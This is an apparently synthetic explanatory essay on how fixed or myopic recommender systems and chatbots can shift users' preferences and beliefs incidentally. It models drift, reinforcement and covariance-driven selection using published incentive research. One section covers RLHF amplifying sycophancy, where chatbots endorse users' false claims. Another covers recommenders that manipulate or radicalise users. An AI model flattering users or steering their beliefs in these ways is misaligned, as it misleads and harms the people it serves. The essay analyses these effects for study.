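# How a fixed AI policy can push people in one direction without any incentive to change them

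## What it means to change someone without an incentive to

Recommender systems and chatbots can change the people who use them even when the systems gain nothing from the change. A recommender system chooses which videos, news stories or products to show people, and a chatbot chooses what to say to them. Over months of use, people pick up some interests and drop others, and they start or stop trusting particular sources. Some of that change would have happened anyway, and some of it comes from the system. Much of the AI safety research on the subject concerns systems that benefit from the change, such as a feed that gets more clicks next month by making its readers more predictable this month.

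Suppose a news app shows a reader one item every morning, either a celebrity story or a long political report. The app scores 1 if she taps the item and 0 if she doesn't. At first, she would tap 30% of celebrity stories and 20% of political reports, so the app shows her a celebrity story every morning for a year. By the end, she has lost track of politics and would tap only 10% of political reports, but she still taps 30% of celebrity stories. The app has collected about 110 taps, the same number it would have expected if her interest in politics had not changed. Assume too that she would have kept up with politics without the app. Then the app has changed her, but the change has not affected its score.

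A system's *policy* is the rule by which it chooses what to show or say, given what it has observed. An *episode* is the stretch of interaction over which an objective adds up reward, which for the news app is one morning. An objective is *myopic* if it counts reward only within the current episode or step, as the app's does. The *user state* is whatever in the reader affects her later behaviour, including her preferences, beliefs, habits and trust. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) use a similar idea, the "cognitive state" $\theta$, which includes anything that affects how a person evaluates what the system does. How much to put into $\theta$ is a modelling choice. Someone who has just eaten breakfast does not want a second one, but few people would call that a change of preferences. Carroll and colleagues would rather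 leave such passing conditions out of $\theta$, but they expect that some will get in, because current methods for learning what people want cannot cleanly separate preferences from moods, beliefs or hunger.

### Frozen, adaptive and retrained systems

A *fixed policy* uses a rule that does not change during the period studied. The simplest kind does not take the reader's history as an input, so it would show her a celebrity story on day 300 for the same reason as on day 1.

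A fixed rule can also adapt to the reader. Suppose the app shows whichever kind of story she has tapped more often over her last fifty visits. The rule stays the same all year, but the stories it selects each morning depend on her past taps. A change in her can therefore alter what the app shows, which can change her again. A chatbot with fixed weights works this way over a long conversation, since the same network reads everything said so far and answers accordingly. In both cases, the system responds to changes in the person without learning anything itself. Carroll and colleagues describe a formal version of this, in which a policy starts from the person's current state at every step and picks the best first action for the next $H$ steps. Its mapping from states to actions stays the same however much the person changes.

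Retraining is different because it changes the rule itself. The company collects a month of taps, refits its model and releases the new version, so the consequences of old recommendations feed into new ones. This can undo myopia without anyone intending it. Carroll and colleagues consider a recommender that predicts a long-run quantity for each candidate item, such as watch time over the whole session (YouTube did this in 2016), and shows the item with the highest prediction. It makes one choice at a time and looks myopic. But when the company repeatedly deploys, logs and refits, each refit estimates how well the latest rule does in the long run, and choosing the item with the highest prediction improves on that rule. These are the two steps of policy iteration, a textbook reinforcement learning method. If the estimates are accurate enough, the cycle converges on the rule that maximises the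 long-run quantity.

Carroll and colleagues qualify this because accurate estimates are hard to get, users and content keep changing, and real platforms filter and re-rank what the model proposes. They suggest that such a system's effective horizon is the longest horizon among its metrics. For the news app that is a single tap, so by this argument retraining on taps alone would not make it far-sighted. Even so, a claim about fixed policies covers the frozen and adaptive apps but not a retrained one.

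### Influence as a departure from what would have happened

To say that the app influenced the reader, we need a baseline. Carroll and colleagues use an inaction policy, $\pi_{\text{noop}}$, which always takes an action that amounts to doing nothing. What "nothing" means for a feed is far from obvious, and they call their choice in one example "somewhat arbitrary". Let $\theta_t$ be the person's state at step $t$, and let $\xi^\theta = (\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1})$ be the path her state takes over $H$ steps.

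The *natural reward evolution* is the distribution

$$\mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}}),$$

that is, all the paths her state could take if the system did nothing, each with its probability. The word "reward" is there because the model represents a person's evaluations at each moment by a reward function that depends on $\theta$.

A policy $\pi$ *influences the reward* if it produces a different distribution:

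$$\mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) \neq \mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}}).$$

An objective $U$ leads to *incentives for reward influence* if every policy that is optimal under it does so:

$$\mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi^*) \neq \mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every optimal } \pi^*.$$

The news app meets both conditions. Its policy leaves the reader less interested in politics than she would otherwise have been, so it influences her. Showing celebrity stories is also the only way to maximise the chance of a tap each morning, so the objective creates an incentive for influence in this sense.

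These definitions don't depend on the size or direction of a change. An app that made half its readers keener on politics and half less keen, with no change on average, would still influence them. So would an app that kept a reader as she was when she would otherwise have changed. In an appendix, Carroll and colleagues give a rough directional definition, under which there is an incentive to influence *towards* a state if that state is the most likely final one under any optimal policy but not under inaction. This is still a property of an objective and its optimal policies, so it doesn't measure how far a given system moves a given person.

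Under the last definition, an objective creates an incentive to influence someone only if every optimal policy influences her. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) describes a recommender whose viewer likes either comedy or drama and will watch anything that suits her taste or is addictive. Two policies get a perfect score, one that matches her taste and one that serves addictive content. If we also assume that only the addictive content changes her, then one optimal policy leaves her unchanged, so the objective creates no incentive for influence. But the system may well be running the other policy, and the definition for policies would cover that influence while the definition for objectives would not.

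### Gain that runs through the person

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) asks whether a system gets anything *through* the change. A precursor, *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020), gives the example of a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online. She cares about her students' test results, and her decision affects attendance, which affects those results. Illness among the students also matters, and she would control it if she could, but her decision has no effect on it. The reviews of her latest paper are neither affected by the decision nor relevant to the test. Attendance is both useful and possible for her to control, so she has a control incentive on attendance but not on illness or the reviews.

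To make this exact, Everitt and colleagues draw a *causal influence diagram*, in which arrows stand for causal effects, one node $D$ is the system's decision, and one or more nodes $U$ are its utility (the quantity it maximises). Their analysis covers a single decision, which may be the choice of one post or the choice of a whole policy. Take some other variable $X$ in the diagram and an alternative decision $d$. Let $X_d$ be the value that $X$ would have had under $d$, and let $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}$ be the total utility if $X$ took that value while everything else still followed from the decision actually made. There is an *instrumental control incentive* on $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$,

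$$\mathbb{E}[\,\mathcal{U}_{X_d} - \mathcal{U} \mid o, \pi^*\,] \neq 0,$$

where $o$ stands for what the system observes when it decides, and $\mathcal{U}$ is the total utility with nothing swapped. In words: keep every other effect of the decision as it is and swap out only its effect on $X$. If expected utility moves, the system's control over $X$ matters to its score.

Everitt and colleagues prove that one can read off the diagram where such an incentive is possible. A diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if and only if it contains a directed path

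$$D \to \cdots \to X \to \cdots \to U,$$

from the decision to the utility, through $X$. To "admit" an incentive is weaker than to have one. If there is no path, no choice of numbers can produce the incentive. If there is a path, some choice of numbers produces it, and the actual numbers may or may not be among them.

In the news app example, suppose first that the objective is the total number of taps over the year, and that the decision is the choice of policy. The diagram has a path from the policy, through the reader's interest in politics, to her taps in later months, because that interest would affect whether she taps a political report. The diagram therefore admits an incentive. But with the numbers above, the app has no incentive to change her interest in politics, since the best policy shows only celebrity stories, and she taps those 30% of the time whatever she thinks of politics.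 If seeing celebrity stories had raised that rate from 30% to 40%, the app would have had an incentive to increase her interest in them.

Now go back to the app as first described, which scores each tap separately. Today's story affects today's tap. It also affects the reader's interests next month, but no arrow leads from next month's interests back to today's tap. There is no path and so no incentive, and this holds even if her appetite for celebrity stories does rise to 40% and the company ends up with more taps. (One part of her state does lie on the path, namely whatever the headline stirs up in the second before she taps, so even this objective can reward arousing her curiosity.)

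*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) has useful terms for the gap between the company's gain and the app's objective. An incentive is *present* when some behaviour would improve performance, and *hidden* when the learner behaves as if the incentive were absent. The incentive to cultivate the reader's appetite is present because a larger appetite would mean more taps over the year, but an app that only ever scores the current tap has no way to act on it.

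### Where the two definitions disagree

The same news app, with the same score, has an incentive to influence its reader under Carroll and colleagues' definition but not under Everitt and colleagues' definition. Carroll and colleagues compare the definitions using a starker case, in which the objective rewards a policy only for its entropy, meaning how random it is. The best policy then acts completely at random. If acting at random happens to take people away from the path they would otherwise have followed, the objective leads to incentives for influence under their broader definition, even though the policy's effect on people played no part in selecting it.

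Everitt and colleagues also note that all optimal policies may affect a variable in a particular way, yet there is no instrumental control incentive on that variable if it has no bearing on utility. In their redesign of a recommender, for example, they replace actual clicks in the objective with the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences. This removes the path from influenced opinions to reward, so the system gains nothing by changing anyone's opinions, but the posts it shows can still change them.

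The definitions can also disagree in the opposite direction. Suppose a version of the news app counts taps over the whole year, and its readers would lose trust in it if it served them clickbait. Its best policy is to stick to ordinary news. If ordinary news also counts as inaction, the readers' states evolve as they would have naturally, so under Carroll and colleagues' definition there is no incentive for influence. But expected taps would fall if the readers' trust were replaced with the level that clickbait would have produced, so there is an instrumental control incentive on trust, which the app satisfies by not interfering with it.

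Carroll and colleagues chose the broader definition deliberately. Earlier work tended to assume that side effects are milder than effects a system is rewarded for. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) named this assumption, calling a part of the world *stable* if unmotivated action is unlikely to harm it. They compare such a part to a puzzle box that comes apart when pressed in the right spots but survives any amount of fumbling. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, since most people can think critically while pulled in many directions, but concede that proving stability is an open problem. Carroll and colleagues reply that many real settings do not look stable, and cite Farquhar and colleagues' own simulated recommender as evidence.

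That seems a good reason for someone deciding whether to deploy a system to prefer the broad definition. But that definition is awkward for studying what happens without an incentive. Under the broad definition, there is an incentive if every optimal policy shifts people, so an optimal system that shifts people without one is close to a contradiction in terms. From here on, therefore, "shaping incentive" has the causal sense, restricted to gains. It means a gain in the system's own objective that the system gets by changing the user state. An *incidental shift* is a change in the user state that the policy causes but that does not improve the policy's objective.

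Ward and colleagues supply a test that helps to distinguish intended outcomes from side effects. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He intended to collect the money, because he would have had no reason to light the fire if the money were coming to him anyway. The loss of the car was a side effect, because he would have lit the fire even if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway. Ward and colleagues prove that an outcome can be intended in this sense only if it lies on a path from decision to utility, which is also the graphical condition for an instrumental control incentive. In the news app example, if the reader were certain to lose interest in politics whichever story the app showed this morning, the political report would still have a 20% chance of a tap and the celebrity story 30%. The app would make the same choice,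 so her loss of interest is a side effect.

### The claim

The shift can still happen without an incentive. Krueger and colleagues note in a footnote that removing or hiding an incentive for a behaviour is "different from prohibiting that behavior, which may still occur incidentally". They add that having no incentive to change people's preferences is different from having an incentive to preserve them, and is often more desirable, because people also change their minds when they hear good arguments. Similarly, Farquhar and colleagues write that a policy trained with their method for removing control incentives may "still systematically affect" the state it has no incentive to control.

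The claim to test is that the incidental effects of a fixed policy on its users are often systematic. If these effects always pushed different people in different directions and largely averaged out, a myopic objective would deal with most of the problem. The claim has two parts. The first is that incidental effects can have a direction, meaning that their average over many interactions need not be zero. The second is that they can add up, so that a push too small to notice on any one day leaves a person, after a year, well away from where she would otherwise have been. The first part could be true and the second false. For example, a feed might nudge all its readers towards celebrity news at breakfast, with the effect wearing off by lunch.

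## Where a consistent direction comes from

A feed with no incentive to change people can still push them in a consistent direction, because it selects items by the same measure every time, such as the chance of a tap. Its selections are therefore not random, unlike the fumbling that leaves Farquhar and colleagues' puzzle box shut. If the items that score well also happen to push people one way, the feed will push people that way, even though the push plays no part in the selection.

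### Drift against noise

Suppose a woman rates how dangerous her city is on a scale from 0 to 100, and each video in her feed moves that rating slightly. Write the change from video $t$ as

$$\Delta_t = b + \varepsilon_t.$$

Here $b$ is the *drift*, the average change per video, and $\varepsilon_t$ is the *noise*, which averages to zero and has standard deviation $s$ (roughly, its typical size). Drift adds up in proportion to the number of videos, so after $n$ of them it comes to $nb$. Noise partly cancels itself. If the noise in each video is independent of the rest, the spread of the total grows only to $s\sqrt{n}$. Drift overtakes noise when $nb = s\sqrt{n}$, which happens at

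$$n = \left(\frac{s}{b}\right)^2.$$

With $b = 0.01$ and $s = 0.2$, the noise in a single video is twenty times the drift, so nobody who watched her for a day would see a pattern. The total drift equals the typical size of the total noise after $20^2 = 400$ videos, or 40 days at ten videos a day.

| Videos seen | Mean shift | Spread | Chance that her rating has risen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.25 | 1 | 60% |
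| 100 | 1 | 2 | 69% |
| 400 | 4 | 4 | 84% |
| 1,600 | 16 | 8 | 98% |

(The last column assumes that the total change follows a bell curve.)

Averaging over many users reveals the drift much sooner. For 10,000 users who have each seen 25 videos, the mean shift is 0.25 points, and the standard error of that mean is $1/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.01$. The shift is 25 times its standard error, so there is no real doubt about its direction. But only about 60% of these users have become more fearful, and 40% less. A researcher who interviewed a dozen of them could easily conclude that the feed doesn't push users in a consistent direction.

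These figures also assume that the noise is independent from one user to the next. It wouldn't be if, for example, a murder in the news raised everyone's rating in the same week. Suppose all users share a part of the noise with standard deviation 0.05. After 25 videos, this shared part adds noise with a standard deviation of $0.05 \times 5 = 0.25$ points to the average. That is as large as the drift, and adding more users won't shrink it. A comparison group that gets the same news but doesn't use the feed would make it possible to remove this shared noise.

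The calculation treats $b$ as constant. It leaves out any tendency of the user's state to return to where it would otherwise be, and any process in which one shift makes further shifts in the same direction larger or more likely.

### Selection as a source of drift

The size and sign of $b$ depend on which items the feed favours. The following derivation does not come from a published source, but it uses only the definition of covariance.

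Let the pool contain $m$ items, and let $e_i$ be the average change in the user's state when she sees item $i$. Let $w_i$ be how often the policy shows item $i$ compared with random display, so that $w_i = 2$ means twice as often. These weights average to 1. The expected change per item shown is then

$$b = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i e_i = \bar{e} + \mathrm{Cov}(w, e).$$

The term $\bar{e}$ is the average effect of everything in the pool, which is what random display would give her. The covariance is the average of $(w_i - 1)(e_i - \bar{e})$. It is positive if the items the policy favours tend to have higher effects than the rest, and negative if they tend to have lower effects.

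For example, suppose half the videos in the pool are alarming and raise her rating by 0.1, and the other half are reassuring and lower it by 0.1. People tap 12% of the alarming ones and 8% of the reassuring ones.

| Display rule | Weights (alarming, reassuring) | Share of alarming videos | Drift per video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1 and 1 | 50% | 0 |
| In proportion to taps | 1.2 and 0.8 | 60% | 0.02 |
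| Always the better-tapped type | 2 and 0 | 100% | 0.1 |

None of these rules uses her fear as an input or scores higher because of it. The proportional rule is fairly mild, since four videos in ten still reassure her. But the noise from mixing the two types has a standard deviation of only about 0.098 per video, so the accumulated drift exceeds the accumulated noise after 24 videos. If other events in her life add independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 per video, that takes 124 videos.

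We can also write the covariance as $\rho\,\sigma_w\,\sigma_e$, where $\sigma_w$ is how much the weights vary, $\sigma_e$ is how much the items' effects vary, and $\rho$ is the correlation between weight and effect. With only two types of video, $\rho$ is 1. In real pools the correlation is usually weaker, but a weak correlation can still produce drift if the feed is selective. Suppose the feed scores 100 candidates and shows the best one, the correlation between score and effect is only 0.1, and the two follow a joint bell curve with $\sigma_e = 0.1$. The best of 100 scores is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the video shown has an expected effect $0.1 \times 2.5 \times 0.1 = 0.025$ above the pool's average. That is slightly more drift than the proportional rule produces with a perfect correlation.

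The Price equation in evolutionary biology has a term of the same form. The equation describes how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next, and *The Price Equation Program* gives the part due to selection as $\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)$, where $w$ is fitness and $z$ is the value of the trait. If offspring have the same trait values as their parents, this covariance is the whole change. For a feed, the pool corresponds to the parents and the stream of items shown corresponds to the offspring. *The genetical theory of multilevel selection* weights each parent by its number of offspring divided by the average number, just as $w_i$ compares an item's showings with the average. The comparison is helpful because a trait can spread in a population by being correlated with fitness, without contributing to it. *Price's equation made clear* warns that not every covariance represents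 selection, although every kind of selection can be written as one. The feed's covariance does represent selection, since the weights are the rates at which the feed selects items.

### Why the items that score well may push one way

So far the link between taps and fear is just an assumption. There are several reasons to expect links like it.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) points out that some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, because more content may exist for them or because people with strong preferences may engage more than people with neutral ones. The paper gives this as a reason why a system that optimises over a long horizon would gain from changing its users. The same differences affect a system that scores only the next tap, since it chooses from the same pool for the same people.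 A football fan is more likely to tap a video about her team than a neutral viewer is to tap anything, so a feed that ranks by tap rate will keep showing her football. If watching also deepens her interest, the weights and the effects are positively correlated.

An abundance of one kind of content works differently. If a pool holds 1,000 alarming videos and 100 reassuring ones, and both kinds have the same distribution of tap rates, the best-scoring video will be alarming about ten times out of eleven, the same as a video picked at random. The imbalance is in $\bar{e}$ rather than in the covariance, so a feed that ignored taps would show it too.

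People may also engage longest with things they don't value most. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) separates the decision to start on something, which people make with their real interests in mind, from how long they carry on, which is more impulsive. Someone at work may want calm music but listen for longer to a favourite singer who distracts her. If she always plays what comes up, a system that maximises listening time gains nothing by offering her calm music. She can steer it by refusing the singer, but if the singer keeps her listening for ten minutes on average and calm music for five, she must refuse more than half the time, and she loses some enjoyment each time. In this model, users steer the system successfully only if they look far enough ahead. Shirali's other examples include a therapy chatbot whose validating replies lengthen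 the conversation but delay progress. The model assumes that people's interests are fixed during a session, so it can explain why tempting items get more weight but can't show whether they change anyone.

In the most worrying case, which Farquhar and colleagues raise as a supposition, the content that most interests a user, given how she already sees the world, would also radicalise her. They call such effects "incentivized side-effects" and leave them to future work. How often the content that most interests users also radicalises them is an empirical question, and the answer could differ by topic.

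### Agreement that scores well

For a chatbot, agreement can play the role that alarm plays in the video feed. Developers commonly ask people which of two answers they prefer, fit a *reward model* that predicts those preferences, and train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). One concern about RLHF is *sycophancy*, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or validate what a user says regardless of its merit.

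Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a result about an idealised version of this training. Let $g$ be any (bounded) property of an answer, $r$ its reward, and $\beta$ the strength of the optimisation. Then, for a given prompt,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{after}}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{before}}[g] = \mathrm{Cov}\!\left(g,\ \frac{\exp(\beta r)}{Z}\right),$$

where $Z$ is the average of $\exp(\beta r)$ over the original model's answers, and the covariance is also taken over those answers. Dividing by $Z$ makes the weights average to 1, so this is the covariance term from the video feed, with possible answers in place of videos. Shapira and colleagues use agreement for $g$ and so describe a change in the chatbot rather than in its users. But the theorem would also allow $g$ to be an answer's effect on the user's beliefs, and it would then give the extra push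 that training adds.

The direction can also be towards correcting the user. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a correct one. For each question, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with public reward models. The endorsing responses scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the prompts, and the corrections generally scored higher on the rest. The researchers then drew several answers from a chatbot and kept the one with the highest score. As they drew more answers, agreement with the error became more common on the prompts where agreement scored higher, and less common on those where correction did. Selecting answers this way would therefore make correction more likely for most of a user's mistakes, and agreement more likely for a sizeable minority.

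Strong optimisation can increase agreement even where corrections score better on average, because a few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards can outweigh many ordinary ones.

This sort of tilt favours whatever the user has said rather than one side of a debate. Suppose a chatbot agrees with everyone, and each conversation moves half its users 0.01 points one way and the other half 0.01 points the other way. After 400 conversations, the average over all users is still zero, but the two halves are 8 points apart. Finding a consistent direction here requires measuring it relative to where each person started.

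### What remains after removing the incentive

Armstrong and Gorman (2021) argue in *Counterfactual control incentives* that taking the user's state out of the objective does not in general break the link between what scores well and what changes people. They criticise Carey and colleagues' version of the redesigned recommender, which predicts clicks from its users' original opinions.

Armstrong and Gorman's example is a mobile game that chooses opponents for new players and earns money when they buy weapons. A new player loses to a stronger opponent, decides that she lost because of the opponent's weapon, and buys one. The redesigned system predicts her purchases as if her ranking of the weapons ($R$) had not changed, but with her knowledge of how to play ($K$) as it really is after the match.

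Suppose the opponent carries either a longsword or a flashier, more expensive sword that is no better. The player learns that swords are useful in both cases, so $K$ is the same and only $R$ differs. With $R$ reset, the system predicts that she will buy the cheaper sword whichever opponent she meets, and it no longer gains by choosing the flashy one. (It doesn't lose by it either. If it broke the tie at random, half the players would still come away overrating the flashy sword.)

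If the flashy sword is replaced with a flashy mace, a player who loses to it begins to learn how maces work, so $K$ and $R$ change together. The system has to predict what a player would buy if she had learned about maces without overrating them, but its data contain no such player. Two rules therefore fit the data equally well. One is that players buy the mace because they rank it highly, in which case resetting $R$ works as intended. The other is that they buy it because they have learned to use it. A system that has learned the second rule will keep matching new players against the mace, because resetting $R$ doesn't change its predictions.

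The general argument rests on *mutual information*, a measure of how much knowing one variable helps predict another. If $K$ and $R$ have mutual information, an action that raised sales by changing $R$ will usually have changed $K$ too, and the changes in $K$ still predict high sales after the designers reset $R$. Armstrong and Gorman accept that the reset may weaken this association, and that in some set-ups it removes it completely, but they see no general reason to expect that. In terms of the covariance, the weights $w$ now depend on $K$, which is still correlated with the effect $e$ on the player's ranking.

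In the comments, Carey and colleagues agreed that influence can remain as a side effect. The reply was that the danger is greater than this suggests, because the system can learn to behave just as if it were manipulating $R$. Another commenter found the example artificial because, in a real game, the choice of opponent would affect sales in other ways too (an opponent might steal everything the player owns). The commenter added that designers could reset $K$ as well as $R$, but that each further reset makes the system worse at raising sales, and that picking opponents at random would be a simpler way to get the same result.

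### A direction that comes from unequal feedback

The display weights can be skewed even when the platform's objective is the user's own utility. *Can Probabilistic Feedback Drive User Impacts in Online Platforms?* (Dai, Flanigan and colleagues, 2024) models such a platform. It has to learn how much the user values each item, and it learns only when she reacts visibly, for instance with a like or a comment. Item $i$ draws a reaction with probability $f_i$, its *feedback rate*, which may have little to do with its value to her. She may reply angrily to a post she hates and say nothing after a useful lesson.

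Dai and colleagues take any standard learning algorithm that expects a reaction every time and adapt it to missing reactions in different ways:

- If it keeps showing an item until the user reacts, an item with $f_i = 0.1$ needs ten showings per reaction on average, and an item with $f_i = 0.5$ needs two. The user tends to see more of the quiet content.
- If it shows each chosen item for a fixed number of rounds, the feedback rate has almost no effect on what she sees.
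- If the number of rounds grows in proportion to $1 + f_i$, an item with $f_i = 0.5$ gets turns about 36% longer than one with $f_i = 0.1$. She tends to see more of the content that provokes reactions.

If the underlying algorithm is sound, all these versions are *no-regret*, meaning their average shortfall compared with always showing the best item shrinks to zero over time. The direction of the skew comes from an engineering choice about missing data, which the designers may have made for unrelated reasons. It can't come from the objective, because that is the same in every version.

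Dai and colleagues ran three algorithms in 100 randomly generated simulations, each with 100 items and 1,000 rounds. On average, all three showed items with high feedback rates less often (correlations between −0.23 and −0.33). This runs against the common worry that provocative posts crowd out everything else, at least for these algorithms. The provocative items still collected more visible reactions (correlations between 0.43 and 0.74), which Dai and colleagues suggest could encourage creators to produce more of them.

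In the model, content doesn't change the user, so the model gives the weights $w$ but not the effects $e$. A drift would follow only if feedback rates were also correlated with effects, as they might be if angry posts both drew more replies and made people angrier. The skew also applies mostly while the algorithm is still learning. As it settles on the best item, it shows little else, so differences in feedback rate among the other items no longer matter much.

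### When there is no consistent direction

The covariance is zero if the policy shows everything equally often, if every item has the same effect, or if there is no linear association between how often an item appears and its effect on people. For instance, if people tap videos with bright thumbnails, and alarming and reassuring videos have equally bright ones, a feed can be optimised for taps, however strongly, without making anyone more fearful than random display would. Similarly, Shapira and colleagues find that the amplification practically disappears if the original model is confident in its own knowledge whatever the user says, because such a model almost never endorses false claims, which leaves hardly any agreeing answers for training to favour.

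It's also possible for scores and effects to be closely related while the covariance is still zero, so mutual information alone doesn't guarantee a direction. Suppose a pool has equal numbers of far-left, moderate and far-right videos, which move a viewer by −0.1, 0 and +0.1. People tap 12% of the videos at either extreme and 6% of the moderate ones. A feed that shows videos in proportion to taps will show fewer moderate ones, but it pushes this viewer left as often as right. It adds noise and no drift. (A feed that learned which extreme she preferred would be another matter.)

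Even when the covariance is zero, the pool's average effect, $\bar{e}$, can still move the user away from where she would have been without the system. As a comment on Armstrong and Gorman's post points out, if all the posts available to a recommender shift opinion on something, opinion will shift whichever ones the system chooses. The two terms can also have opposite signs. In the 2022 simulation by Carroll and colleagues, users drifted one way under random recommendations and the other way under a myopic policy. Carroll and colleagues treat random display as an approximation to having no recommender. Only the covariance counts as influence relative to that baseline, but $\bar{e}$ also counts if the comparison is with having no feed at all.

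A drift can also be real but too small to matter. If $b$ were 0.0001 with $s$ still at 0.2, the crossover for one user would come after 4 million videos, or about 1,100 years at ten a day. A platform with 10 million users could still detect the drift after 25 videos each, because the mean shift would be about eight times its standard error. Large platforms can easily be statistically certain of a drift's direction, but that certainty is little evidence that anyone has changed noticeably.

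The covariance can change even when the policy is fixed. The rule "show what people tap" stays the same while the pool and the audience change. Alarming videos may get more taps during a crime wave, and reassuring ones may get more once people have tired of the subject. If the covariance changes sign every month or so, the resulting push will look like drift within any one month but like noise over several years.

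## When repeated shifts cancel, settle or compound

A push of 0.01 points per video can leave a person a fifth of a point from where she would otherwise have been, or it can move her to the end of the scale. The result depends on how her state responds once it has moved.

Go back to the woman who rates how dangerous her city is from 0 to 100. Let $x_t$ be the gap, after $t$ videos, between her rating and the one she would have had without the feed. The drift is still $b = 0.01$ per video, and the noise still has a standard deviation of $s = 0.2$ and is independent from one video to the next. The new part is a term that depends on the gap itself:

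$$x_{t+1} = x_t + c\,x_t + b + \varepsilon_t.$$

If $c$ is negative, she tends to return to where she would otherwise be. This is a *restoring force* of strength $k = -c$. For example, she might walk home safely every night and forget what she watched. If $c$ is positive, a shift makes further shifts in the same direction larger. This is *reinforcement* at rate $g = c$. For example, a frightened person may pay closer attention to the next crime report.

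### Four outcomes from one set of numbers

With $b = 0$ and $c = 0$, the shifts cancel when averaged over many people like the woman. She still wanders, because nothing brings her back. Her total shift has a typical size of $s\sqrt{t}$, which is 2 points after 100 videos and 6.3 after 1,000.

Now restore the drift and add a restoring force of $k = 0.05$. The average shift after $t$ videos is

$$\frac{b}{k}\left(1 - (1-k)^t\right),$$

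which approaches $b/k = 0.2$. At that point, the 0.01 she gains from each video equals the 5% of the gap that she loses. The average has practically reached 0.2 by the hundredth video, and another thousand videos add nothing. The spread between people also stops growing, at $s/\sqrt{1-(1-k)^2} \approx 0.64$, so most people's distance from their baseline owes more to noise than to drift.

With drift but no restoring force or reinforcement, the average shift is simply $bt$, or 1.0 after 100 videos. With reinforcement at $g = 0.05$, it is

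$$\frac{b}{g}\left((1+g)^t - 1\right) = 0.2 \times (131.5 - 1) \approx 26.$$

| Case | Average shift after 100 videos | Spread between people | Chance that her rating has risen |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drift | 0 | 2.0 | 50% |
| Drift with restoring force | 0.2 | 0.64 | 62% |
| Drift alone | 1.0 | 2.0 | 69% |
| Drift with reinforcement | 26 | 82 | 62% |

Reinforcement makes the average shift about 130 times as large as it is with a restoring force, yet the chance that any one person has moved upwards is the same. This is because reinforcement multiplies any shift that has already happened, including the noise from the first few videos. A woman whose first dozen videos happened to reassure her will probably go on becoming less afraid, even though the drift is towards more fear. With drift alone, the chance that a person has moved upwards approaches 100% over time, but with reinforcement it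 never exceeds 63%.

An average of 26 with a spread of 82 doesn't fit on a scale from 0 to 100, so the formula can only describe the early stages. Reinforcement has to weaken at some point, and if it comes from the feed, it stops once every video is alarming. Suppose again that alarming videos raise her rating by 0.1 and reassuring ones lower it by 0.1, and that the feed shows more alarming videos as she grows more afraid and taps more of them. To produce $g = 0.05$, the feed would have to be very responsive, with each extra point of fear raising the share of alarming videos by 25 percentage points. If it started from an even mix, it would show only alarming videos once her rating had risen by two points. From then on, her rating would rise by a steady 0.1 per video, which is fast but no longer compounds. The feed's rule stays the same throughout, and the feed need not gain anything from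 her fear.

Reinforcement from the feed, $g$, can counteract a person's tendency to return to where they started, $k$. If $g < k$, the average shift settles at $b/(k-g)$, where $b$ is the average push per step. With $b = 0.01$ and $k = 0.05$, the shift settles at 0.2 without reinforcement and at 1.0 when $g = 0.04$. When $g = 0.06$, it never settles. A modest change in how strongly a feed responds to its users can therefore turn a small, stable shift into one that compounds.

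The cases also differ in what happens if she deletes the app. With the restoring force above, half of her shift disappears in the time it would have taken to watch 14 videos. If the shift only accumulated, it stays. Any reinforcement that came from the feed's response to her taps stops, but if fear has changed what she notices elsewhere, reinforcement may continue without the feed.

### Moving together and moving apart

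The drift $b$ moves everyone in the same direction. Reinforcement can also move people away from a dividing point and from each other. For example, if $b = 0$, $g = 0.05$, and half the users start one point above their baseline and half one point below, then after 30 videos the two groups average 4.3 points above and 4.3 points below. The average over all users is still zero, so a platform that tracked only this average would see no change. It could detect the change by measuring the spread, or the average distance between each person's current state and her starting point.

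With both a common drift and reinforcement, the dividing point moves to $-b/g$, here $-0.2$. People below it can expect to move further down, even though the drift pushes everyone up. For example, someone whom noise has carried to $-0.3$ gets $0.01$ from the drift and $-0.015$ from reinforcement.

This can be worked out exactly using the Pólya urn, a standard example in probability theory. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. In a news app, each red ball stands for a reader's past tap on a celebrity story, and each blue ball for a past tap on a political report. Each day the app picks one of her past taps at random and shows her a story of that kind, and she always taps it. Each reader has her own urn, and the app's rule never changes.

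If $r$ of the $n$ balls are red, the expected share of red after the next draw is

$$\frac{r}{n}\cdot\frac{r+1}{n+1} + \frac{n-r}{n}\cdot\frac{r}{n+1} = \frac{r}{n}.$$

The expected share never changes, so celebrity stories stay at about half across all readers. But each reader's own share settles, because adding one ball to a thousand moves it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. It is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0% and 100%, so half the readers end up with more than three quarters of their stories of one kind. The first few draws largely decide which kind.

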